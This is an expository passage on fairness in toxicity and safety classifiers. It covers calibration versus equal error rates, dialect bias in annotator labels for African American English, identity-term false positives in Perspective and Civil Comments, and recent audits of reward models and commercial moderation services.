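Calibrated scores can have different PPVs in different groups. The corrected scores are calibrated, but 82% of the messages flagged at 0.5 are harmful in A and 62% in B. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) uses this difference to get equal error rates from calibrated scores at a single threshold. For example, with the earlier base rates of 2% and 10%, suppose a classifier can flag 1% of the harmless messages and miss 20% of the harmful ones in both groups. Its flags are then right 62% of the time in the first group and 90% in the second. If the flagged messages get scores of 0.62 in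 the first group and 0.90 in the second, and the rest get 0.004 and 0.02, the scores are calibrated and the error rates at a threshold of 0.5 are equal.

The theorem still holds, because harmful messages have an average score of 0.50 in one group and 0.72 in the other. At a threshold of 0.7 the system would flag nothing in the first group, so a vendor whose customers choose their own thresholds cannot promise equal error rates to all of them. Reich and Vijaykumar got the method to work on COMPAS, but it needs informative data, and its decisions generally differ from the ones that minimise total loss.

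Pleiss and colleagues kept calibration at every score and relaxed the error constraint instead. They found that calibration is compatible with only one error constraint at a time, such as an equal *a*, an equal *b* or an equal weighted sum of the two. To meet the constraint, their method makes the scores worse in the group with the lower error by replacing the scores of randomly chosen messages with that group's base rate. If the original classifiers cannot be improved, no other calibrated classifiers that meet the constraint make fewer errors.

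In moderation, the group that loses accuracy could be the one that needs protection. Suppose 2% of messages are harmful in one group and 10% in another, and harmful messages score 0.5 on average in the first group and 0.7 in the second. To equalise these averages, the system has to give a random third of the second group's messages a score of 0.10, whatever they contain. That lets more abuse through and raises the average score of the second group's harmless messages from 0.033 to 0.056, compared with 0.010 in the first group.

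Sometimes it is impossible to equalise even one error rate while keeping scores calibrated. The least informative calibrated classifier gives every message its group's base rate as a score, so the average score of harmless messages in A cannot exceed 0.24 or match B's 0.41. Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to equalise false positives on COMPAS. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) avoids the random replacement by gathering different amounts of information for each group, but it also equalises only one error rate.

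Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how much unfairness remains to be distributed. For any score that is calibrated over all messages,

$$\delta_C + \delta_B = \text{MSE}\times\bigl(P(B\mid\text{harmful})-P(B\mid\text{harmless})\bigr)$$

Here δ<sub>C</sub> is the difference between the groups' harm rates at the same score, and δ<sub>B</sub> is the difference between their average scores for messages with the same label. Both are averages weighted most heavily where the two groups overlap. MSE is the mean squared error, and the bracket is B's share of the harmful messages minus its share of the harmless ones. Before the correction, the example has δ<sub>C</sub> = 0.0162 and δ<sub>B</sub> = −0.0027, which add up to 0.0135. The correction removes the miscalibration, so δ<sub>C</sub> is zero, but δ<sub>B</sub> is now 0.0131 and the total has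 hardly changed.

Differences in opposite directions can cancel in this sum, so some differences can be large even when the total is small. Still, the identity shows why better prediction helps with both problems. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on COMPAS, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they raised the total by making the predictions less accurate.

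### The case for one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, set a threshold based on how harmful false positives and false negatives are, and apply that threshold to everyone. Two messages with the same chance of being harmful are then treated the same. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) adds that miscalibrated scores are unfair because they have the same effect as applying different thresholds to different groups.

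On this view, false positive rates are a poor test because they depend on messages far from the threshold. If a mosque starts posting prayer times, the false positive rate for comments that mention Muslims falls, although the system treats every other comment as before. Worse predictions can also lower the rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised false positive rates on COMPAS data by discarding information about Black defendants until the AUC for that group was 0.57, barely better than guessing. Equalising the rates with separate thresholds meant holding white defendants to a stricter standard. Where 25% was the best threshold for everyone, it required 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants.

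However, they don't consider calibration sufficient. A bank could base calibrated risk scores only on postcode and use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants. The classifier that scored every comment mentioning Muslims at 0.5 has the same defect.

### The case for equal false positive rates

Someone who posts a harmless comment has little reason to care how reliable flags are on average. They would naturally compare themselves with other people who post harmless comments, and under the formula, their risk of being wrongly flagged depends on how much abuse other people in their group write. Kleinberg and colleagues don't take sides, but they describe a similar objection, which is that harmless members of the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

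The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several arguments of this kind. For Lazar and Stone, unfairness arises when a model works less well for disadvantaged people and its developer could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have trouble providing evidence that they differ from their group's average. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also questions the focus on calibration, arguing that people don't usually see a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias.

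Caring about errors need not mean requiring equal false positive rates, though. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) compares the ratio of false positives to misses across groups, and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. In the table above, the first group has 40 of each and the second has 200 of each. The ratio is therefore the same in both groups and gives no reason to suspect unfairness, even though their false positive rates differ fivefold.

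### Both aims in moderation

The argument for one threshold is strongest when the same person would be harmed by either error. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper from a team at Facebook, gives the example of chemotherapy, where a patient suffers from either needless treatment or a missed cancer. In moderation, a false positive mainly harms the person who posted and a miss mainly harms readers, so the platform has to decide how to weigh one against the other. The paper recommends that messages at the threshold be equally likely to be harmful in every group if errors are equally serious in every group, and allows different thresholds if they aren't.

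That partly addresses the concern about silenced speakers. If wrongly blocking a comment is four times as harmful as missing an abusive one, the threshold is 0.8. If a platform decides that wrongful blocking is nine times as harmful as a miss when the speaker belongs to a targeted minority, the threshold for those speakers is 0.9. But a classifier that receives only text cannot identify those speakers. The platform can instead raise the threshold for comments that mention the minority, but this also lets through more abuse aimed at that minority.

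Contested labels undermine both tests. Suppose that in the group with a 10% base rate, 40% of the messages labelled harmful are actually harmless, whether flagged or not. The true PPV is then 48% instead of 80%, and the true false positive rate is 5.5% instead of 2.2%. Neither measure would reveal the problem, because both are calculated from the same faulty labels.

The choice also depends on what a flag does. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with outcomes for people. But when a flag blocks a post, the false positive rate measures a harm to speakers, and a large gap between groups is a good reason to improve the classifier or reconsider how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Closing the gap is less useful as a target, because an operator can do it by making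 the classifier worse.

Calibration matters more than equal error rates when ranking messages for review. If reviewers cannot read everything, they find the most harm by starting with the highest calibrated scores. To narrow the gap in error rates in the two-group example, they would have to skip group B messages with a 40% chance of harm or spend time on group A messages with an 18% chance. This reasoning assumes that posts stay up while they await review. If the software hides a comment until a moderator accepts it, as Talk does, a needless review also silences the speaker for a time.

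Logging a score does the speaker almost no harm, and calibrated scores let the operator estimate how much abuse a community receives. But the harm grows if the operator later suspends accounts that collect three flags. At the table's false positive rates and with independent errors, a person who posts 100 harmless comments has a 0.8% chance of suspension in the first group and a 38% chance in the second.

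## Dialect and the labels that classifiers learn from

A safety classifier learns what counts as harmful from messages that people have labelled. The labellers are often crowd workers who see a short text and know nothing about its author. If they misread a dialect, their mistakes become part of the training data. African American English is the best-documented case, but the same could happen with any dialect, including those of Arabic.

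### African American English in the 2019 studies

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets widely used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowd workers had labelled each tweet in the smaller collection, of about 25,000, as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and each tweet in the larger, of about 100,000, as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Neither collection recorded the tweeters' race or dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect from the words. They used an existing statistical model of which words go with which racial groups, built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. For each tweet, the model gives a probability of African American English and of "white-aligned" English.

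The probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one. Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of the white-aligned ones. It also failed to flag 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had called offensive or hateful, but only 1.1% of those in African American English.

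Yet overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94% against 88%. The classifier got 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English wrong, so its overall error rate could be as low as 6% only if such tweets were rare. Annotators must have labelled at least about seven in eight of the African American English test tweets offensive.

That share is partly due to researchers having gathered the tweets by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech. As Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, some terms common in African American English appeared on Twitter more often than others on the list, so the search returned too many tweets in the dialect. A classifier trained on these tweets learns a base rate for the dialect that does not hold on Twitter at large.

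Both teams therefore also ran their classifiers on tweets that nobody had selected for offensive words. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets, one of which two of the team had helped create. They applied the classifiers to samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in African American English and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. For each dataset, the table shows the harmful class with the widest relative gap against African American English.

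| Who labelled the training tweets | Class | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (16,849 tweets) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Activists (6,909) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowd workers (24,783) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers (20,360) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers (91,951) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

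Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the second dataset because its creator considered them experts, but the classifier trained on it still marked tweets in African American English as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned tweets. The only significant gap in the other direction came from the classifier trained on the first dataset, which marked 0.1% of tweets in African American English as racist, compared with 0.3% of white-aligned tweets.

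These general tweets had no harm labels, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. To control for vocabulary, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank and some reversed. Among tweets with the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which Black speakers typically use innocuously, the classifier trained on the 24,783 tweets marked a smaller share of the African American English ones as hate speech (58% against 65%) but a larger share as offensive (42% against 35%). Among tweets with the word "bitch", the classifier trained on the largest dataset marked 7.4% of the African American English ones as hateful and 2.7% of the others. Vocabulary thus accounts for part of the gap but probably not all of it. Davidson and colleagues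 also note that the model that estimates dialect may rely on some of the same words that annotators find abusive, which would make the comparison partly circular.

Inferred dialect is a crude proxy for race. Many Black authors write in standard English some or all of the time, and many people who aren't Black use features of African American English. Sap and colleagues checked their result on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave tweets by African American authors a 20% probability of being offensive on average, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. When they grouped tweets by inferred dialect, the figures were 39% and 19%. The gap by authorship is smaller, as expected if many of the African American authors' tweets contain little dialect, but it doesn't depend on using dialect as a proxy for race.

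### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether the annotators' lack of context contributed to the labels by having crowd workers relabel 1,351 of the tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Some saw only the text. Others also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and were told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The rest were encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Each worker said whether a tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

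| Answers of "yes" for African American English tweets | Text only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the declines were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the additional information explains the difference.

The experiment shows that labels depend on context, but not which labels are right. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes a common interpretation, that the original labels were wrong because better-informed annotators did not repeat them. But the workers, about three quarters of whom were white, may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), warns that prompts like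 those in the experiment can sometimes reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

A text-only classifier also lacks the information that annotators had about the author, so labels made with that information help most when the dialect is recognizable from the wording.

### What annotators believe

Annotators also bring their own views to the task. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts. They then asked 173 people to rate 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rating each post. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard set that measures racist attitudes.

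Beliefs mattered most for posts that were hostile to Black people. In the study with 15 posts, participants who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. A labelling team with many such people would train a classifier to miss racist abuse.

The associations were much weaker for posts in African American English. In the study with 15 posts, no belief predicted how offensive participants found these posts, although participants with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call them racist (a correlation of 0.09). Only five of the 15 posts were in the dialect, which limits what this result can show. In the larger set of posts, conservative annotators rated those in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist, and the difference was larger for posts that contained the reclaimed n-word.

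Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, which Sap and colleagues had not expected. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore do little to improve these labels unless they also know the dialect well. Sap and colleagues suggest including annotators who speak the dialect or who understand that its distinctive words aren't inherently toxic.

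Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API. For posts hostile to Black people, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they call this part a pilot study. The result fits the idea that classifiers reflect some annotators' views more than others, but it is weak evidence on its own.

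### Insults among friends and reclaimed slurs

Members of a group often use words with one another that would be insulting from an outsider. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity levels than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues draw on linguistic research about "mock impoliteness", playful insults that help LGBTQ people cope with hostility. Perspective's scores did not reflect this use. White nationalists can also write politely, so comparing average toxicity is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects the beliefs behind a polite post.

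In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested for the problem more directly. They wrote thousands of short English test cases, both hateful and harmless, and kept the 3,728 on which at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label. The harmless cases include 81 that use reclaimed slurs, such as one in which a speaker uses the "-a" form of the n-word to call himself the freshest in the room. The researchers tested two versions of BERT, an early language model, which they had trained on different hate speech datasets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja.

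| Share flagged as hateful | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful uses of slurs (144 cases) | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs (81) | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Harmless swearing (100) | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Every model flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The two sets aren't matched case for case, so the figures don't precisely measure how well the models rank cases, but they leave little doubt that the models failed to tell the two uses apart. Disagreement among annotators cannot explain the errors, because Röttger and colleagues had removed the disputed cases. Removing them also made the test easier in one respect than real moderation, where even members of a community often disagree about a slur, as Chance and colleagues found.

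The near-perfect results on swearing show that the models did not simply react to rude words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, suggest that training data contains plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. They argue that over-blocking and missed abuse both occur because models classify messages by their vocabulary and not by what they do. The figures for slurs fit this argument, since the models that flagged most reclaimed uses also missed between a third and three fifths of the hateful ones. These models are from 2020, so the results don't show how a current guard model would perform.

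### Reward models and newer language models

More recent research compares pairs of texts that have the same meaning but are in different dialects, which deals with the objection that speakers of different dialects may write about different things. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers so that developers can train it towards answers people prefer. Like a safety classifier, a reward model learns from human judgments, and its scores can affect how safely the chatbot behaves.

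Mire and colleagues used software rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English. They counted a reward model as accurate when it gave the better answer the higher score. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in the African American English version it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

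The models also gave the converted answers lower scores, but this result depends on the conversion. Speakers of African American English had rated the conversion method 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored African American English significantly lower, nine scored it significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Reward models normally score responses to a prompt, and these texts had none, so this test is not conclusive either. Awkward wording could also contribute to the models' lower accuracy on converted text, but that finding is better established than a general preference against the dialect.

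In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose language models on 2,019 human-written pairs of the same kind. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, which Hu had tested as a moderator. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on several traits, and tended to rate the African American English version as less polite, less intelligent and more aggressive. The gap generally grew when a model saw both versions together, so it could matter more for a system that compares messages to rank them for a moderator than for one that scores each message alone.

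Naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap larger. In the 2019 experiment, the same kind of information made tweets in the dialect seem less offensive to crowd workers. The two studies measured different things, but an instruction that helps human annotators may not also help a language model that labels messages in their place. Trait ratings also do not measure how many harmless messages a guard model would block, since a message can seem rude without reaching the threshold for harm.

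### How a calibrated score inherits the error

How far annotators' mistakes distort a multicalibrated score depends on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose that in some cell a fraction *r* of the messages in a dialect are harmful, and that annotators recognise all of those but also label a fraction *a* of the harmless ones harmful. The calibrated score is then

$$s = r + (1-r)\,a$$

If annotators label a random 10% of the dialect's harmless messages as harmful, a completely harmless message gets a score of 0.10, and one with a 50% chance of being harmful gets 0.55. Under the earlier rule that a person reviews anything scoring above 0.3, messages in the dialect would go to review once their true chance of harm exceeded 22%, instead of 30%. The damage is modest because the errors are spread evenly across the harmless messages.

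In practice, annotators are likely to make the same mistake on the same words. Suppose 950 of 1,000 messages in the dialect are harmless. Annotators again mislabel 10% of these, or 95, but nearly all 95 contain the same word, which the annotators misread.

| Messages in the dialect | Number | Labelled harmful | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Harmless, with the misread word | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
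| Other harmless | 850 | 5 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags 150 messages, of which 100 are harmless. An audit based on the labels would show that 93% of the flags are correct and that the false positive rate is 1.2%, but the true figures are 33% and 10.5%. The audit would also show almost no calibration error, either for the dialect as a whole or for any row of the table.

Checking smaller groups can make this worse. Suppose the classifier had scored the 100 messages with the misread word at 0.4, because annotators understood the same word correctly in other dialects. The multicalibration algorithm would find a labelled harm rate of 0.9 in this group and add 0.5 to each score, pushing all 100 messages over the threshold. The total squared error would fall by 25 when measured against the labels, but it would rise from 16 to 81 when measured against the truth, since none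 of the messages is harmful.

If the operator knows the rate of mislabelling, the formula can be reversed to recover the true harm rate:

$$r = \frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

But using the average rate of 10% doesn't help here, because it only lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.89. The operator would need to know that annotators mislabel 90% of harmless messages containing this word, which requires new labels from people who understand the dialect. Reducing the system's sensitivity for the whole dialect is not a good substitute because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it also leaves speakers of the dialect with less protection from abuse.

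*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* notes that even with perfect labels, a model can learn a false link between African American English and abuse, and can exaggerate it. Multicalibration is useful in that case if its groups include the dialect, because the algorithm can correct scores that do not match the labels.

### When annotators disagree

The example assumes that each message has a correct label. People who understand every word of a message sometimes still disagree about whether it is acceptable, and the label then depends on whom the platform asks. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count*, studied how this affects different groups of readers. In their data, 16,221 US respondents gave 501,540 ratings of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, saying how toxic each comment was and whether it should stay up. For the same comments, women were more likely than men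 to want removal (33% against 30%), and Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to want it than white respondents.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation. In each of 2,000 runs, they drew a team of 20 respondents and let one member's recorded answer decide whether each comment stayed. They calculated how much the removals lowered the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as rated by each group. When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With teams that matched the US population, women had a larger reduction than men (17.5% against 14.9%). Black readers had the smallest reduction of any racial group, and lesbian, gay and bisexual readers had a smaller reduction than other readers.

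Each comment had only about five ratings, so the deciding moderator's own rating may make up much of a small group's rating of that comment. This could exaggerate the benefit of having members of that group on the team. Chen and Lee also simulated larger panels, using a model to fill in the missing decisions, which should reduce this problem. When five moderators decided by majority vote, Black readers remained less protected than white readers until about 60% of the moderators were Black. The simulation doesn't cover whose harmless comments a team removes, and the respondents were online workers, not professional moderators. It supports only the limited conclusion that a representative team can still leave some groups less protected when the majority's standards differ from theirs.

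A classifier can learn from annotators' disagreement as well as from the majority's answer. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Developers can model each annotator separately, model groups of annotators who share characteristics, or predict how the answers will be distributed. The paper's own system predicts both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Moderators choose the level of disagreement at which a comment goes to a person. A harmless joke that two of five annotators consider abusive could then go to review, whereas under majority labels it would get the same label as a joke that nobody objected to.

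Predicted disagreement doesn't show which annotators object. Jury learning, which Chen and Lee recommend, addresses this by letting an operator specify which groups the classifier should reflect and in what proportions. But the operator needs personal information about annotators, which is often sensitive or unavailable, and people in the same demographic group may still judge a message differently. For African American English, knowledge of the dialect may be a better basis than race for choosing the jury, given that Black and white annotators rated the dialect's offensiveness similarly.

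All these methods need more labels than most datasets provide. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators per message, while many of the tweets in the 2019 studies had three to five. More annotators won't help if they all make the same mistake. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", but when Sap and colleagues published their study, Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. If none of the annotators knows the expression, they may all label the sentence toxic, and a model trained to predict disagreement between them will then predict that they agree.

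## Comments that mention identity groups, and users who state their own

A safety classifier can over-block comments about a group even when the annotators made no mistakes. If most comments that contain a word are abusive, the classifier may learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse and give high scores to harmless comments that contain it. This happens mainly with names for groups that receive a lot of abuse, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

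### How "gay" became a signal of toxicity

Jigsaw, which runs Perspective API, found that early versions of its own toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, as described in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so roughly 58% of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. The same calculation gives about 19% for "Muslim", 11% for "black" and 6% for "heterosexual".

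In this data, the word "gay" helps predict abuse, since about 58% of the comments containing it are abusive. A classifier that scored all of these comments at 0.58 would be calibrated on them, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag all the harmless ones. Its scores would also be far too high on a forum for gay men, where few comments with the word are abusive.

Dixon and colleagues dealt with this by adding harmless text containing the affected words, until comments with each word were no more likely to be toxic than comments in general. Harmless comments of this kind were scarce, so they took 4,620 extracts from Wikipedia articles. They balanced the data separately for each range of lengths because toxic comments tend to be short.

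The researchers tested the result on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by filling templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" with 51 identity terms. The additions reduced the variation in false positive rates between terms by 29% and hardly changed the AUC on ordinary comments (0.959 instead of 0.960). Adding the same number of randomly chosen extracts didn't help, so the improvement depended on which text was added.

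Who suffers from the bias depends on how a website uses the scores. If it removes comments above a threshold, people who write about being gay are more likely to have harmless comments removed. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if it holds all comments for review and starts with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word "gay" appear sooner and everyone else's appear later.

### Civil Comments and two ranking measures

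Template sentences are much simpler than real comments, so the same team released Civil Comments for more realistic tests. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the dataset, which contains 1.8 million online forum comments with toxicity labels. For 450,000 of them, crowd workers also recorded which groups the comment mentions. They judged by meaning rather than by a list of words, so a comment about same-sex marriage counts as mentioning gay people.

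About 8% of all the comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people, 21% of those that mention transgender people and 14% of those that mention women. Jigsaw used a model to find some of the comments that mention identities, so these shares may differ from those on the original forums.

Borkan and colleagues also introduced two versions of AUC that compare comments about a group with the "background", meaning all other comments:

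- BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a toxic background comment scores above a harmless comment that mentions the group. A low value means that the group's harmless comments are at risk of false positives.
- BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a toxic comment that mentions the group scores above a harmless background comment. A low value means that a threshold is likely to miss abuse that mentions the group.

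The first version of Perspective's toxicity model scored harmless template sentences with the word "homosexual" above toxic ones without it more often than not (BPSN 0.43). After Jigsaw added harmless examples, BPSN rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". On real comments, the gains were mostly limited to short ones, where Jigsaw had added the most text. Results did not improve for short comments that mention Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no text.

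Neither measure tests calibration, and making scores more accurate can lower BPSN. In the earlier two-group example, correcting the scores lowers group B's BPSN from 0.64 to 0.34 and raises its BNSP from 0.56 to 0.98. BPSN falls because the correction moves most of B's harmless messages up to 0.40, above the many harmful messages in A that score 0.18. A low BPSN with a high BNSP can therefore mean that the classifier overreacts to an identity word, or that the group has a high base rate and the classifier separates its harmful and harmless messages poorly.

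### Commercial services in 2024

Comparing sentences that differ by one word avoids this ambiguity. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of an audit that used more than five million queries to test five commercial services: Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On average, a sentence scored 0.24 higher with "gay" than with a word for the majority group. Words for Latino people mostly lowered the score slightly. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test.

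The problem that Dixon and colleagues described persists in newer datasets. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of sentences with neutral words for minorities had a hate speech label.

A classifier that relies on identity words also misses hate that doesn't use them. On ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written statements that often insult groups without slurs, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the services' scores for some hateful statements. By contrast, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

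Perspective missed most of the hateful statements in ToxiGen partly because they scored below the threshold. Its AUC was 0.83, so it ranked the statements fairly well, and an operator could catch more of the hateful ones by lowering the threshold.

### Calibration for eight identities

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) measured calibration directly on comments that mention particular groups. The study used 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, including 160,000 to train DistilBERT, a small language model, and 20,000 to test it. With ordinary training, the model scored well overall, with an AUC of 0.94 and an ECE of 0.013. But for each of the eight identities, ECE was higher on comments that mention it than on comments that mention no identity.

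The table shows how much higher the ECE is than the background's, for ordinary training and for two methods intended to make the model fairer. The last row gives the background's ECE.

| Comments that mention | Number in test set | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 566 | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 |
| Men | 506 | +0.033 | +0.085 | +0.010 |
| Christians | 474 | +0.032 | +0.049 | −0.008 |
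| White people | 276 | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Muslims | 247 | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
| Black people | 146 | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 |
| Jewish people | 83 | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |
| No identity | 18,217 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |

With ordinary training, the gap grows almost steadily as the groups get smaller. ECE is biased upward in small samples, so some of this pattern is probably noise. Surana's confidence intervals exclude zero for all eight groups, but they come from resampling the same comments, which doesn't remove that bias. ECE also has no sign, so the table can't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

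Jin and colleagues provide better evidence that at least part of the gap is real. They also used DistilBERT and eight identity groups from Civil Comments. Correcting the scores with information about group membership cut a smoothed version of ECE in the worst group from 0.119 to 0.025. The test comments were the same before and after, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the original error.

### Training for fairness

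Reweighting makes rare kinds of comments count more during training. Surana grouped the comments by identity and label, so that harmless comments about Muslims, for example, formed one group, and weighted each comment in inverse proportion to its group's size, up to a limit of 50. This raised BPSN for all eight identities, including from 0.80 to 0.92 for gay and lesbian people. But BNSP fell for every identity with enough toxic comments to measure it, and the AUC within each identity didn't change. Reweighting had shifted the scores of comments that mention these identities relative to the background, without making the model better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones.

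Calibration worsened at the same time. The gap for comments that mention white people tripled, from 0.077 to 0.232. Both figures come from the same 276 comments, so small samples are unlikely to explain the increase. The result also fits the two-group example, where better calibration lowered BPSN. If a group has a high base rate, lowering its scores can improve BPSN while making them less accurate.

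The average score can fall even when more harmless comments would be removed. Among harmless comments that mention white people, reweighting lowered the mean score from 0.21 to 0.13 but raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%. The score for one of these comments, "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A platform that automatically removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would have removed about one in ten of these harmless comments with the reweighted model, compared with almost none with the ordinary model.

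Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) gives more weight during training to whichever group the model currently handles worst. It removed any clear difference in calibration between the groups, but only by making calibration bad for all of them. Overall ECE was 0.134, ten times the figure for ordinary training. Equal calibration errors are of little use to an operator if a score of 0.8 is unreliable for every group.

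### Adjusting or deferring the model's decisions

Surana then tried three changes that don't alter the trained model. One of them, temperature scaling, divides the model's logits by a single fitted number, as Hu did with general-purpose models. The best number was 1.0 for all three versions of DistilBERT, which leaves the scores unchanged. Temperature scaling can make scores more or less extreme, but it can't lower them for one group and raise them for another. It also can't lower all the scores together, which might have helped with Group DRO because that method raised the scores of harmless comments in general.

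Separate thresholds for each identity also did little to reduce the differences in error rate. With ordinary training and the usual threshold of 0.5, the error rate for comments that mention white people was 19.9 points higher than for the background. Choosing a threshold for the group reduced the difference to 19.7 points. For comments that mention Muslims, the difference grew from 9.3 points to 11.2. A threshold chosen on a few hundred comments may not suit other comments, and no threshold can separate harmless from toxic comments that have the same score.

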